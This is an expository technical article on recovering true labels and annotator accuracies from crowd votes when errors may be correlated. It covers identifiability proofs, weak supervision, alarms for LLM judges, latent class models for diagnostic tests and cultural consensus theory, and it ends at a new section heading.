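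Gu's result also applies to group models if each group's opinion is one of the hidden variables. The opinions are related because they all depend on the true label, so two members per group are generally enough to recover how the opinions are distributed. With two classes, three such groups then generally identify the true label's prevalence and each group's accuracy. The result relies on dependence between the hidden variables, so it doesn't show that related errors about a single true label help. Each test's errors must still be independent given the hidden variables, and the number of hidden variables must be known.

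### Training a classifier on the items' features

All these methods use only the votes. An end-to-end method also uses the items themselves, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a comment. It trains a classifier $f$ to predict the true label from an item's features $x$, together with a confusion matrix for each annotator:

$$P(v_{nm}=j\mid x_n)=\sum_kA_m(j,k)\,f_k(x_n).$$

Here $f_k(x_n)$ is the classifier's probability that item $n$ belongs to class $k$. Training adjusts the classifier and the confusion matrices to maximize the probability of the collected labels, treating each label as a separate observation.

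Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023) prove in *Deep Learning from Crowdsourced Labels* that a training criterion scoring each annotator's labels separately can recover the confusion matrices and the classifier even if annotators' errors are dependent. If annotator B copies annotator A, B's labels add less information than an independent annotator's would, but they don't pull the estimates towards A's mistakes. The criterion never compares A's and B's labels, so their excess agreement can't be mistaken for accuracy.

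The proof relies on other assumptions instead:

- **Errors unrelated to features.** Given the true label, an annotator's errors must not depend on the item's features. The method therefore still assumes a form of conditional independence, but between each annotator and the features instead of among the annotators. Copying is allowed. Blurred images that everyone finds hard are not, because the blur is visible in the features.
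- **Near-specialists.** For each class, some annotator must report that class for nearly all its items and almost never for others. The probability that this annotator reports class $k$ is then close to $f_k(x)$.
- **Near-certain items.** For each class, some item's features must leave almost no doubt that it belongs there. The labels that annotators tend to give such an item reveal a column of each confusion matrix.
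- **A suitable classifier and enough data.** The network must be able to represent the true class probabilities closely, and the labelled annotator–item pairs must be a random sample.

Without such conditions, the matrices can be re-mixed as in a pair table, with $A_mQ$ and $Q^{-1}f$ fitting the labels equally well.

With unlimited data, the weaker "sufficiently scattered" condition can replace both the specialists and the clear items. If the items' class probabilities are varied enough, even that condition is unnecessary for the annotators. Their stacked confusion matrices need only have full rank, and choosing the solution whose predictions are most spread out then identifies the model. All these results hold only up to renaming the classes.

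In one test without specialists, five weak machine classifiers each labelled about a tenth of 10,000 images of handwritten digits. A network trained with the extra term that favours spread-out predictions was 87.2% accurate on new images, compared with 60.3% without the term and 83.1% when trained on majority labels. On photographs labelled by 59 human workers, the corresponding figures were 85.9%, 80.4% and 79.6%. These comparisons support the conditions on the classifier's predictions, but they don't isolate the effect of dependent annotators.

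### Two thousand copies of a coin flip

Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) test dependence directly in *End-to-End Weak Supervision*. Their system, WeaSEL, trains two neural networks together, each to match the other's output. The first takes an item's features and the sources' votes, gives each source a positive weight for that item, and produces a weighted vote. The second predicts the label from the features alone.

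The task was to tell professors from teachers by their biographies. One source always gave the true label. Another voted by coin flip, and the researchers copied its votes between 2 and 2,000 times. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. WeaSEL consistently matched the AUC of a classifier trained on the true labels, which was 0.967. Snorkel, a widely used weak-supervision package, and the triplet methods stayed at about 0.5.

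No method that uses only the votes could have solved this problem. The copies agree perfectly with one another and are unrelated to the accurate source, so the votes fit equally well if the coin flips are the truth and the accurate source is guessing. A correct dependency graph wouldn't help either, because it would have only two clusters. The features make the problem solvable because a classifier can learn to predict a person's occupation from a biography but can't learn to predict a coin flip.

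In a second test, the researchers copied a deliberately misleading source up to ten times. WeaSEL's F1 score held steady, while those of the other methods fell quickly. In both tests, the other methods ran without information about which sources were copies, because the software didn't support it or didn't converge when given it.

The evidence for WeaSEL's robustness is experimental, and that robustness depends on details of its design. Its weights must be positive, which assumes that sources aren't worse than chance. With the ordinary sources, allowing negative weights lowered its F1 score on the biographies from 86.8 to 71.9. Rühling Cachay and colleagues also saw the two networks agree on a useless solution when training ran for too long. They recommend stopping early using a small labelled validation set, so the safest version of the method uses some gold labels.

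A bad source that votes by coin flip is also easy to reject. If the copied source instead marked every angry comment as abusive, a classifier could learn to predict its votes from the wording, and the two networks could agree on which comments are angry as easily as on which are abusive.

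## Arbitrary correlation: why the votes then fix no unique truth

Every method so far restricts how annotators' errors can depend on each other. Some allow no dependence, and others allow it only between known pairs of annotators, within groups, or where the items' features reveal it. Without any such restriction, every possible assignment of true labels fits the votes perfectly, however many annotators and items there are.

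### The proof

Let $P(v)$ be the distribution of vote patterns. Let $g(k\mid v)$ be any rule that gives the probability of true label $k$ for an item with votes $v$. The rule can be as crude as "the true label is whatever annotator 1 reports". Now define

$$d(k)=\sum_vP(v)\,g(k\mid v),\qquad P(v\mid k)=\frac{P(v)\,g(k\mid v)}{d(k)}.$$

These numbers are never negative and sum to one where they should, so they are a valid set of prevalences and a valid distribution of votes within each class. Mixing the classes gives

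$$\sum_kd(k)\,P(v\mid k)=P(v)\sum_kg(k\mid v)=P(v),$$

which is the distribution we started with. So any rule, combined with any votes, makes a model that reproduces those votes exactly. The converse also holds, because any model that fits the votes implies some probability of each true label given each pattern, and those probabilities are a rule. The models that fit are therefore all the rules there are. Conditional independence narrows them down by requiring $P(v\mid k)$ to be a product with one factor per annotator, which hardly any rule satisfies.

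With two classes, a rule has one free number for each vote pattern, so recruiting more annotators adds free numbers, from eight with three annotators to 1,024 with ten. Labelling more items makes the estimate of $P(v)$ more precise but provides no information about $g$.

Using the items' features doesn't make the true labels recoverable unless something also limits how errors depend on those features. Hayes, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Weak Learning*, point out that if a source's label may depend freely on both the true label and the features, a model can fit the source's labels perfectly from the features alone. The classifier's predicted true label then has no effect on the fit.

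### Five truths for one vote table

Take three annotators who are each 80% accurate on balanced classes and err independently. All three agree on 52% of items, each is outvoted on 16%, and every pair agrees on 68%. Here are five rules that fit this vote table exactly:

| The true label is | Share of positive items | Accuracy of annotators 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The one implied by independent errors | 50% | 80%, 80%, 80% |
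| Annotator 1's vote | 50% | 100%, 68%, 68% |
| The majority vote | 50% | 84%, 84%, 84% |
| The shared vote if all agree, otherwise the dissenter's | 50% | 68%, 68%, 68% |
| Positive only if all three say "positive" | 26% | 76%, 76%, 76% |

If annotator 1 is always right, each of the other two is right only when agreeing with annotator 1, which happens on 68% of items. If the majority is always right, each annotator is wrong only on the 16% of items where the other two outvote them.

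Each rule implies a different pattern of dependence between the annotators' errors. If annotator 1 is always right, annotators 2 and 3 are both wrong on 16% of items, compared with about 10% if their errors were independent. If the majority is always right, no two annotators are ever wrong on the same item.

All the annotators beat chance in every row, by both accuracy and informedness, so assuming that they do rules out none of the rows. Yet the majority rule and the dissenter rule give opposite labels to 48% of the items. The votes don't determine the prevalence either. Suppose only 1% of items are truly positive, drawn at random from those that all three annotators call positive. Each annotator then has a sensitivity of 100% and a false-positive rate of 49.5%, which still beats chance.

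### What disagreement rules out

The votes do exclude some accuracies. Suppose two annotators disagree on a share $D$ of items with two classes. Exactly one of them is right on each of those items, and on the rest they are both right or both wrong. Their accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ must therefore satisfy

$$|p_1-p_2|\le D,\qquad D\le p_1+p_2\le 2-D.$$

If two annotators disagree on 20% of items, their accuracies differ by at most 20 points and sum to between 20% and 180%. If one is known to be 95% accurate, the other is between 75% and 85% accurate. If neither accuracy is known, both could be 90% or both could be 10%.

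For larger groups, the annotators' average accuracy is highest if the majority vote is always correct and lowest if it is always wrong. The average accuracy of the three annotators above is therefore between 16% and 84%. In a very large crowd of independent annotators who are 80% accurate, about 80% vote with the majority on almost every item, so the range is 20% to 80%. The upper limit equals the true accuracy, but the lower limit is still far below chance. Disagreement therefore limits how accurate the annotators can be on average, but even complete agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate.

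### Computing every consistent evaluation

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into a procedure for checking language models that grade other models' work. The user states a requirement, such as "every judge is right on more than half the items of each class". For each possible composition of the answer key, meaning how many items have each true label, the procedure uses linear equations and inequalities on whole-number counts to find every number of correct grades that each judge could have. If no composition lets all the judges meet the requirement, it raises an alarm. The alarm should never be false, because the procedure makes no assumption about how errors are related and considers evaluations with correlated errors as well as independent ones.

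The worked example has 25 pairs of chatbot answers, each graded "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". That gives 351 possible compositions. One grader is GPT-4 and the other is a panel of the benchmark's authors. They gave these grades:

| | Panel: A | Panel: B | Panel: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4: B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4: tie | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The published counts allow an answer key under which both graders exceed 50% on all three labels, although Corrada-Emmanuel reports that none exists. If the panel's own grades were the key, the panel would be perfect and GPT-4 would be right on three of the four A's, ten of the 18 B's and all three ties, so an alarm set at 50% should not have gone off.

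A stricter requirement does trigger it, namely that both graders be right on more than two-thirds of the items with each label. The panel said "A" only four times, so at most five items can truly be A's. It said "tie" three times, which allows at most four true ties, and GPT-4 said "B" ten times, which allows at most 14 true B's. That accounts for at most 23 of the 25 items, so at least one grader must fall short. Measured against a majority of human experts, GPT-4 was right on only 25% of the A's and the panel on only 14% of the ties, but the grades alone can't prove failures that large.

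Comparing totals also misses some disagreement. Two judges who each said "A" ten times and "tie" ten times have identical totals, but they may never have agreed on an item. If they never did, counting pairs of grades shows that their accuracies sum to at most 100%.

The alarm doesn't identify which judge is at fault, and it doesn't go off if all the judges share a mistake. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that a disputed answer key can be entered as one more judge, in which case an alarm may mean that the key is wrong. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) separates consistency, which anyone can check without an answer key, from soundness, which requires one. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) explains that the counting also applies to multiple-choice exams. Answer "b" means something different in each question, so the share of questions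 whose correct answer is "b" isn't informative about the subject, but it is still used to calculate which overall grades are possible.

### Aggregating labels when error rates have known limits

If an analyst knows a limit on each annotator's error rate, the votes can restrict the labels themselves. *Optimally Combining Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2015) treats aggregation as a game. The analyst chooses the labels, and an imaginary opponent then chooses true labels that make as many of them wrong as possible, without breaking the limits on the annotators' error rates. Code both the votes $h_i(x_j)$ and the true labels $z_j$ as +1 and −1. For $n$ items, the limits are then linear constraints:

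$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}h_i(x_j)\,z_j\ge b_i\quad\text{for each annotator }i.$$

The quantity on the left is the annotator's accuracy minus their error rate. The best strategy minimizes worst-case errors and does not require independence.

The paper illustrates the idea with three classifiers, three items and error rates of 33%. Suppose each classifier makes at most one mistake. If all three call every item positive, any one of the items could still be negative. But if the first classifier calls only item 1 negative, the second only item 2 and the third only item 3, all three items must be positive, because any other true labels would give some classifier more than one mistake. The majority vote is then right on every item.

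The same reasoning works on the table of 68% agreement. If the majority were always right, there would be 2.52 correct votes per item on average. If all three annotators are at least 80% accurate, the average must be at least 2.4. Each split item that the majority gets wrong lowers the total by one correct vote, and each unanimous mistake lowers it by three. The majority can therefore be wrong on at most 12% of items, so its accuracy is at least 88% however the annotators' errors are correlated, close to the 89.6% that independence implies. If the annotators are only known to be at least 70% accurate, the guarantee for the majority vote falls to 58%, and the analyst would get a better guarantee by following a single annotator.

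So good limits on error rates can largely replace the independence assumption. *Scalable Semi-Supervised Aggregation of Classifiers* (2015) estimates these limits from labelled training data, which must come from the same source as the new items.

### Rival models of dependence

Statisticians usually model dependence with one or two parameters rather than allowing arbitrary correlation, as the proof does. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the wrong dependence model can bias estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests, comparing likelihoods may not reveal which model is wrong.

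Koukounari and colleagues describe two common ways to model correlated tests. In a random-effects model, each patient has a hidden trait, drawn from a bell curve, that makes all the tests more or less likely to be positive. In a finite mixture model, some patients are such clear cases that every test classifies them correctly, and the tests err independently on the rest. If a share $\eta$ of infected patients are clear cases and a test detects a share $w$ of the other infected patients, its sensitivity is $\eta+(1-\eta)w$.

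A small calculation shows how two accounts of difficulty can fit the same votes and disagree on accuracy. Suppose that classes are balanced and that all annotators have the same accuracy on any given item. Let $\delta$ again be informedness, but let it now vary between items. The votes of $M$ annotators reveal only the averages of $\delta^2$, $\delta^4$ and so on, up to the highest even power no greater than $M$. Accuracy depends on the average of $\delta$ itself. Compare these two accounts:

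| | Some items are easy | Some items are hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 20% of items, everyone right | 36% of items, everyone guesses |
| Second group | 80% of items, 75% accuracy | 64% of items, 89.5% accuracy |
| Average of $\delta^2$ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average of $\delta^4$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 75.3% |

With up to five annotators, the votes would be identical under both accounts. A sixth annotator separates the two, because the number of "positive" votes is even on 60.6% of items under the first account and 57.8% under the second. That gap would equal two standard errors with about 1,200 items, and other accounts could still match all six annotators' votes. This fits a rule of thumb that Koukounari and colleagues draw from the literature. They say the two common descriptions are very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer, and hardly any medical study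 has more than ten.

Real data can look better or worse than this. Koukounari and colleagues fitted the independence model, the random-effects model and the finite mixture model to five schistosomiasis tests on 220 adults in Ghana. All three fitted well, with estimated prevalences of 15% or 16%. Among 258 children in Uganda, no model was rejected by the simulation-based check of fit, but the estimates differed more:

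| | Independence | Random effects | Finite mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 47% | 48% | 52% |
| Sensitivity of a first stool examination | 79% | 79% | 73% |
| Specificity of the urine dipstick | 80% | 81% | 88% |

The gaps are about as large as the standard errors, so they aren't alarming by themselves. But agreement between models is also weak evidence that their estimates are right. In simulated data with a true prevalence of 8%, the random-effects model gave estimates such as 12.3% and 37.5%, even though that model had generated the data.

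*Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* (Asselineau, Paye and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where fit did separate the candidate models. The study tested 623 French patients with stomach or bowel illness for the bacterium campylobacter, using five tests. Bacterial culture, the usual reference, misses cases because contact with air can stop the bacteria from growing. Three of the other tests detect campylobacter antigens, so their errors may be related. All five tests were negative for 522 patients and positive for 41.

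The independence model predicted only 34 patients with five positive results, and every check rejected it. A model with dependence among all five tests did better but was also rejected. A model with dependence only among the three antigen tests had the best score on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes parameters. The overall checks didn't reject it, though only narrowly, and checks on pairs of tests found a problem with two pairs. Its estimates were 10.5% for prevalence and 82% for the sensitivity of culture, with a 95% interval from 70% to 90% for the sensitivity. Leaving out any one of the antigen tests barely changed the estimates.

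The conclusion about culture from this careful analysis agrees with what microbiologists know of the bacterium. But Asselineau and colleagues used fit to choose only among the structures they tried. The rule "a patient is infected exactly when the culture is positive" also fits all 623 patients perfectly if the other tests' errors can be related in any way. We can exclude that rule because we know how campylobacter grows.

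### The appeal to simplicity

One could reasonably reply that these rivals are contrived, and that we should prefer the independence model if it fits because it is simpler. Applied researchers reason this way. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* calls independent errors "a plausible expectation" for different ways of reading a genetic variant, and reports no convincing evidence of correlated errors.

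With three annotators, the independence model is no simpler, by parameter count, than a model in which annotator 1 is always right and the other two annotators' errors may be correlated in any way. Both models have seven parameters, and both fit the votes perfectly.

Assuming independence is easier to justify when there are more annotators. Ten annotators produce 1,023 free frequencies, which the independence model must match with 21 parameters. If it does, it is reasonable to believe that some hidden property of the items explains why the annotators agree. But that property may not be the true label, as with the annotators who judged anger instead of abuse. Preferring the independence model for its simplicity therefore assumes that the property that best explains the agreement is the one the analyst asked about.

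*Latent Class Analysis of Noninvasive Methods and Liver Biopsy* shows how much can depend on this. It compares liver biopsy with three noninvasive tests in about 117 people with hepatitis C. The researchers chose the independence model because it had the lowest Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC}=-2\log L+q\log n,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood, $q$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of patients. With 117 patients, an extra parameter for dependence has to raise the log-likelihood by about 2.4 before it pays for itself, so in small samples the criterion can favour independence when it is false. Under the chosen model, biopsy detects only 30% of cirrhosis cases, while two of the noninvasive tests detect more than 90%. That may be right, since a biopsy samples a tiny part of the liver. If the noninvasive tests share errors, however, biopsy could be much better than it looks.

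The appeal to simplicity also has a practical answer. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that allowing for dependence between tests among infected people reduced precision very little, and it recommended doing so even when researchers aren't sure there is any. Okkaoglu and colleagues say researchers should ideally fix the dependence structure in advance, based on how the tests work. Both recommendations are sensible, but they replace one assumption with a weaker one.

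### How a few gold labels settle the matter

The proof also shows what is missing. An annotator's accuracy is

$$\sum_vP(v)\,g(v_i\mid v),$$

where $g(v_i\mid v)$ is the probability that annotator $i$'s vote is right for an item with pattern $v$. Unlabelled items provide $P(v)$, and gold labels on a random sample of items provide $g$. No assumption about dependence is necessary.

Combining gold labels with unlabelled votes gives a more precise estimate of accuracy than using gold labels alone. Suppose an analyst has 100 random gold labels for the three annotators who agree on 68% of items. Using only these labels, the standard error for an accuracy of 80% is four percentage points. If the analyst also has enough unlabelled items to know $P(v)$ precisely, and averages the gold labels within each vote pattern before combining the patterns, the standard error falls to about 2.9 points. Matching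 that with gold labels alone would take about 190 of them.

Gold labels are more useful on items where the annotators disagree. All five rules in the earlier table label unanimous items the same way (with 98.5% probability, under independence), so gold labels on those items do little to distinguish the rules. One gold label on an item where annotator 1 is outvoted rules out either "annotator 1 is always right" or "the majority is always right". If the analyst picks items at random, there is a 95% chance that 18 gold labels include at least one such item. Deliberately choosing split items takes fewer gold labels, but the analyst must then weight the results by how common each vote pattern is.

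Averaging within vote patterns stops working when there are many annotators, because most patterns then contain no gold labels. A model has to cover those patterns, and the dependence it assumes between annotators could matter again. Albert and Dodd studied this situation in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008). According to a US National Institutes of Health summary, *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, even a small percentage of gold labels made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed dependence.

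The percentage of people who need gold labels depends on how many of those labels fall in the rarer class. Koukounari and colleagues ran simulations with 250 people and a prevalence of 8%. When a fifth of the people had gold labels, only about four of those labeled were infected, which explains why some sensitivities were still off by ten points. With 1,000 people, the remaining bias was close to negligible. When half the people had gold labels, the specificities had little bias at either sample size, whichever model was fitted.

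Hayes and colleagues found something similar in weak supervision. Training a classifier on the sources' labels and a few gold labels at the same time consistently raised its F1 score by two to five points over methods that treat the two steps separately. They leave open how many gold labels make the true label identifiable.

### Gold labels combined with limits on a judge's errors

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine gold labels with limits on error rates. They want to estimate how often a language model's answers fail, using a few human labels and a much larger number of labels from a single automated judge. Let $\theta$ be the failure rate, $b$ the probability that the judge flags a failure and $a$ the probability that it flags a good answer. The judge then flags a share

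$$a+(b-a)\,\theta$$

of all answers. This is one equation with three unknowns. Limits on $a$ and $b$ narrow the possibilities. If the judge flags 30% of answers, catches between 80% and 90% of failures and wrongly flags between 10% and 20% of good answers, the failure rate is between 14% and 29%.

Shen and colleagues estimate all three unknowns by maximum likelihood from both sets of labels, but restrict $a$ and $b$ to 75% credible intervals derived from the human labels. For example, suppose humans find ten failures among 50 answers, and the judge flags eight of the failures and four of the 40 good answers. The intervals are then about 60% to 88% for $b$ and 7% to 18% for $a$. They narrow with more human labels.

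The limits add no new information because they come from the same human labels that the likelihood already uses. They stop the estimates from taking implausible values when human labels are scarce, but they introduce some bias when a limit excludes the true rate. That will happen fairly often, since two independent 75% intervals both contain the true values only 56% of the time. Shen and colleagues derive the trade-off between bias and variance for the case where the judge's rates are fixed at assumed values.

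On simulated and real evaluation tasks, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than the alternatives'. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and uses separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. The largest gains came with the fewest human labels. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of human labels, the alternatives would need about 10% and 43% more labels to match those reductions. Limits from an outside source, such as an earlier audit of the same judge, could help more, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed since.

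## Cultural consensus theory: recovering what a group holds to be correct

The methods described so far try to recover a true label that exists apart from the annotators, such as whether a patient has a disease. Anthropologists use almost the same mathematics to find out what a group believes. An ethnographer who asks townspeople which illnesses are contagious knows neither the group's accepted answers nor which people know them best. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) estimate both from the pattern of agreement, an approach that became known as cultural consensus theory. Writing soon after a public dispute over whether Margaret Mead had misdescribed Samoa, they wanted an objective way to judge how far to trust an account of a culture.

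### Three axioms and a model of guessing

The theory calls annotators informants. The items are questions, and the answer key is the set of answers that the group shares. The theory has three axioms:

- **Common truth.** One answer key applies to every informant.
- **Local independence.** Given the key, the informants' answers are conditionally independent.
- **Homogeneity of items.** Each informant has the same competence on every question.

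Competence, written $D_i$, is the probability that informant $i$ knows the answer to a question. An informant who doesn't know it guesses evenly among the $L$ options, so the probability of giving the answer in the key is

$$D_i+\frac{1-D_i}{L}.$$

Someone with a competence of 0.7 on a five-option test is therefore right 76% of the time. Competence can't be negative, which is the theory's version of the better-than-chance assumption.

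Now take two informants. They both know the answer with probability $D_iD_j$, and then they agree. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, and they agree with probability $1/L$. Their overall rate of agreement is

$$M_{ij}=D_iD_j+\frac{1-D_iD_j}{L},\qquad\text{so}\qquad D_iD_j=\frac{L\,M_{ij}-1}{L-1}.$$

The last expression is the agreement rate corrected for guessing. It equals the product of the two informants' competences, which is the rank-one pattern that the spectral methods use. To find the competences that best fit all the pairs, Romney and colleagues use a form of factor analysis that ignores the diagonal of the agreement matrix. They then apply Bayes' rule to each question. For true–false questions, this gives informant $i$'s answer a weight of $\log\frac{1+D_i}{1-D_i}$, the log-odds weight from earlier in different notation.

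*Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (Batchelder and Romney, 1988) allows informants to favour one answer when they guess. Let $g_i$ be the probability that informant $i$ says "yes" when guessing. The informant says "yes" to a fraction $D_i+(1-D_i)g_i$ of the questions whose answer is "yes" and a fraction $(1-D_i)g_i$ of those whose answer is "no". The difference between these fractions is $D_i$, so competence on yes–no questions equals informedness.

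Bias in guessing can mislead the agreement formula. Suppose half the correct answers are "yes" and two informants, each with a competence of 0.5, say "yes" whenever they don't know. They agree on 75% of questions, so the formula gives each a competence of 0.71. As in the spectral methods, the bias doesn't affect the covariance of their responses, which gives the true competence of 0.5 if the analyst knows what share of the correct answers are "yes".

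Batchelder and Romney also show that their model has the same structure as the standard two-class latent class model, but with people and questions exchanging roles, so that the hidden classes contain questions instead of respondents. It is therefore a Dawid–Skene model with questions in place of patients and informants in place of anaesthetists. It has the same label-swapping ambiguity, which Batchelder and Romney suggest resolving by choosing the version in which most informants say "yes" more often when the answer is "yes" than when it is "no".

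### A test with known answers

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students in a student union at the University of California, Irvine, who answered 40 true–false general-knowledge questions of medium difficulty. They estimated each student's competence from agreement alone and compared it with the student's score, corrected for guessing. The correlation was 0.93. In two multiple-choice class exams, with 60 and 35 students, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.89.

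The reconstructed key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. It was wrong about the statement that an actor named Burton played Spartacus, which most students believed. Romney and colleagues report that the calculated probabilities were very close to 0 or 1 for every question, so the model gave this wrong answer a probability near 1 too.

Average competence was 0.54 when estimated from agreement and 0.49 when estimated from scores. Romney and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the Spartacus question and partly to sampling error. That question could account for the whole gap only if every student had missed it. Differences in difficulty may also have contributed, because questions that are hard for everyone raise estimates based on agreement.

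They repeated the analysis with only four students, chosen so that two were strong and two weak:

| | Competence from agreement among the four | From agreement among all 41 | From the student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weak student | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Second weak student | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| First strong student | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Second strong student | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

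The model got 37 of the 40 questions right using only the four students' answers. It assigned a probability of at least 99% to its answer on 28 questions, and all 28 answers were correct. All three mistakes were on questions where the students split two against two.

### Checking for a single culture

If the axioms hold, one factor should explain all the agreement apart from sampling error. Romney and colleagues look for a first factor on which every informant has a positive entry and whose eigenvalue is several times the second eigenvalue. For the 41 students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, and the rest declined slowly.

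They applied the same check to interviews that Weller had conducted in a Guatemalan town of 21,000 people. Informants classified 27 diseases as contagious or not contagious, and as needing hot or cold remedies. Many writers had assumed that people across Latin America shared a belief in the hot-cold distinction.

| | Contagion | Hot and cold |
|---|---|---|
| Informants | 24 | 23 |
| Variance explained by the first four factors | 69%, 8%, 5%, 3% | 23%, 20%, 10%, 10% |
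| Informants with a negative entry on the first factor | 0 | 11 |
| Average correlation between two informants | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The contagion answers easily pass the model's checks, with an average competence of 0.82. The hot–cold answers fail all of them. In case the informants came from two cultures, Romney and colleagues refitted the model to the 12 with positive entries, but the first two factors were again almost equal. They concluded that these informants had no coherent shared belief about which diseases need hot or cold remedies.

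Data can pass the check even when an axiom fails. A competence of 0.82 implies a 91% chance of giving the shared answer about any disease. With 24 such informants, we would expect about three of the 27 diseases to have unanimous answers and fewer than one to have seven or more dissenters. Instead, nine diseases had unanimous answers and four had at least seven dissenters. Some diseases were harder to classify than others, which violates the third axiom.

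The model's stated confidence is therefore too high for the hard questions. It assigns more than 99.99% confidence to every classification, including that of tonsillitis, which 14 informants called contagious and 10 did not. Romney and colleagues report that even fairly large differences in difficulty did little damage in simulations, but they advise against relying heavily on the inferred answer to any particular question.

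Researchers have turned "several times" into a rule of thumb that the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, and some now ask for five. Batchelder and Romney call the eigenvalue comparison only a "mild" test of fit. One weakness is that the ratio depends on the number of questions. With unlimited questions, a single answer key would make the second eigenvalue zero, so a ratio of three would be strong evidence against the model. But sampling error alone can produce a sizeable second eigenvalue when there are only 40 questions.

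The rule can also pass a sample that contains two cultures. Suppose they are equally large, all informants are equally competent, and the two answer keys agree on a share $a$ of the questions. With many questions, the ratio of the eigenvalues is

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}=\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Even if the cultures' keys disagree on 20% of questions, the ratio is four to one and every entry on the first factor is positive. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes replacing the ratio with a measure of proportional reduction in error. Such measures assess how well a model predicts informants' answers by comparing its errors with those of a simpler baseline.

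### How many informants are needed

Romney and colleagues calculated the minimum number of informants needed to recover most of a true–false key at a chosen level of confidence. The table gives some of their results for equally competent informants.

| Share of questions settled correctly | Required confidence in each answer | Competence 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
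| 95% | 99% | 23 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 29 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 99% | 99.9% | over 30 | 23 | 16 | 12 | 7 |

For a competence of 0.7, the entry is nine informants. Each is right 85% of the time, so each vote multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by $0.85/0.15$, or about 5.7. A five-to-four majority isn't enough for 99% confidence, but a six-to-three majority gives odds of 182 to one. At least six of the nine will be right on 96.6% of questions, which meets the 95% target.

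These samples are far smaller than the 300 to 1,000 people that textbooks on psychological testing recommend. Romney and colleagues argue that so few are enough because their assumptions are strict and informants agree strongly on cultural knowledge. The table applies only if those assumptions hold, including the assumption that there is a single answer key to recover. It also treats the competences as known, although an analyst has to estimate them from the same answers.

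Romney and colleagues found that about five true–false questions were as reliable as one fill-in-the-blank question. People who are guessing rarely write the same wrong word, so almost every match on a fill-in-the-blank question comes from shared knowledge.

### Several answer keys

Under a model with one answer key, members of a minority culture can look like ignorant members of the majority. Suppose 20 informants belong to one culture and ten to another, everyone has a competence of 0.8 in their own culture, and the two cultures' keys agree on 70% of the questions. With enough questions, the first eigenvalue is just over three times the second and all the entries of the first eigenvector are positive, so the sample passes the rule of thumb. The model estimates competence at about 0.78 for the majority and 0.48 for the minority, and where the keys differ, it returns the majority's answers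 with near certainty.

In 2012 Anders and Batchelder published a version of the theory that estimates several answer keys and assigns each informant to one of them. If informant $i$ belongs to culture $t_i$, and $Z_{tk}$ is 1 when culture $t$ answers "yes" to question $k$ and 0 otherwise, the basic idea is

$$P(\text{informant } i \text{ says yes to question } k)=D_i\,Z_{t_ik}+(1-D_i)\,g_i.$$

Agreement can separate two cultures on true–false questions when informants guess evenly. Corrected agreement is still $D_iD_j$ between members of the same culture, but it is $r\,D_iD_j$ between members of different ones, where $r=2a-1$. Each informant can be drawn as a point in a plane at distance $D_i$ from the origin, so that the corrected agreement between two informants is the inner product of their points. Members of the same culture then lie in the same direction, and the cosine of the angle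 between the two cultures' directions is $r$. In the example $r$ is 0.4, so the directions are 66 degrees apart. An analyst can therefore recover which informants share a culture, how competent they are and how similar the keys are.

As with the medical tests for several related diseases, two informants per culture are enough if the cultures' answer keys are correlated, but three are needed if the keys agree on exactly half the questions.

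Later work extends the idea to other kinds of answers. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) fits several cultures to answers on a continuous scale. It also develops two checks of the model's central assumptions, which compare data simulated from the fitted model with the real answers. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) does the same for ordered categories such as "disagree" to "agree", and its model includes differences in question difficulty and in how people use the scale. *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups* (Anders, Alario and Batchelder) describes CCTpack, a software package for applying these models.

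In *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, Mueller and Veinott reanalysed Weller's interview data on beliefs with a mixture model designed to find groups that disagree with one another. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) extends the continuous model to samples in which several incompatible sets of answers coexist, and links those answers to neural-network representations of the questions.

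The answer key can also consist of ranges. For example, people may agree on a range of percentages for the word "likely" rather than a single number. In *The interval truth model*, Kloft (2024) has informants answer with intervals and estimates a consensus interval.

### Consensus in the World Values Survey

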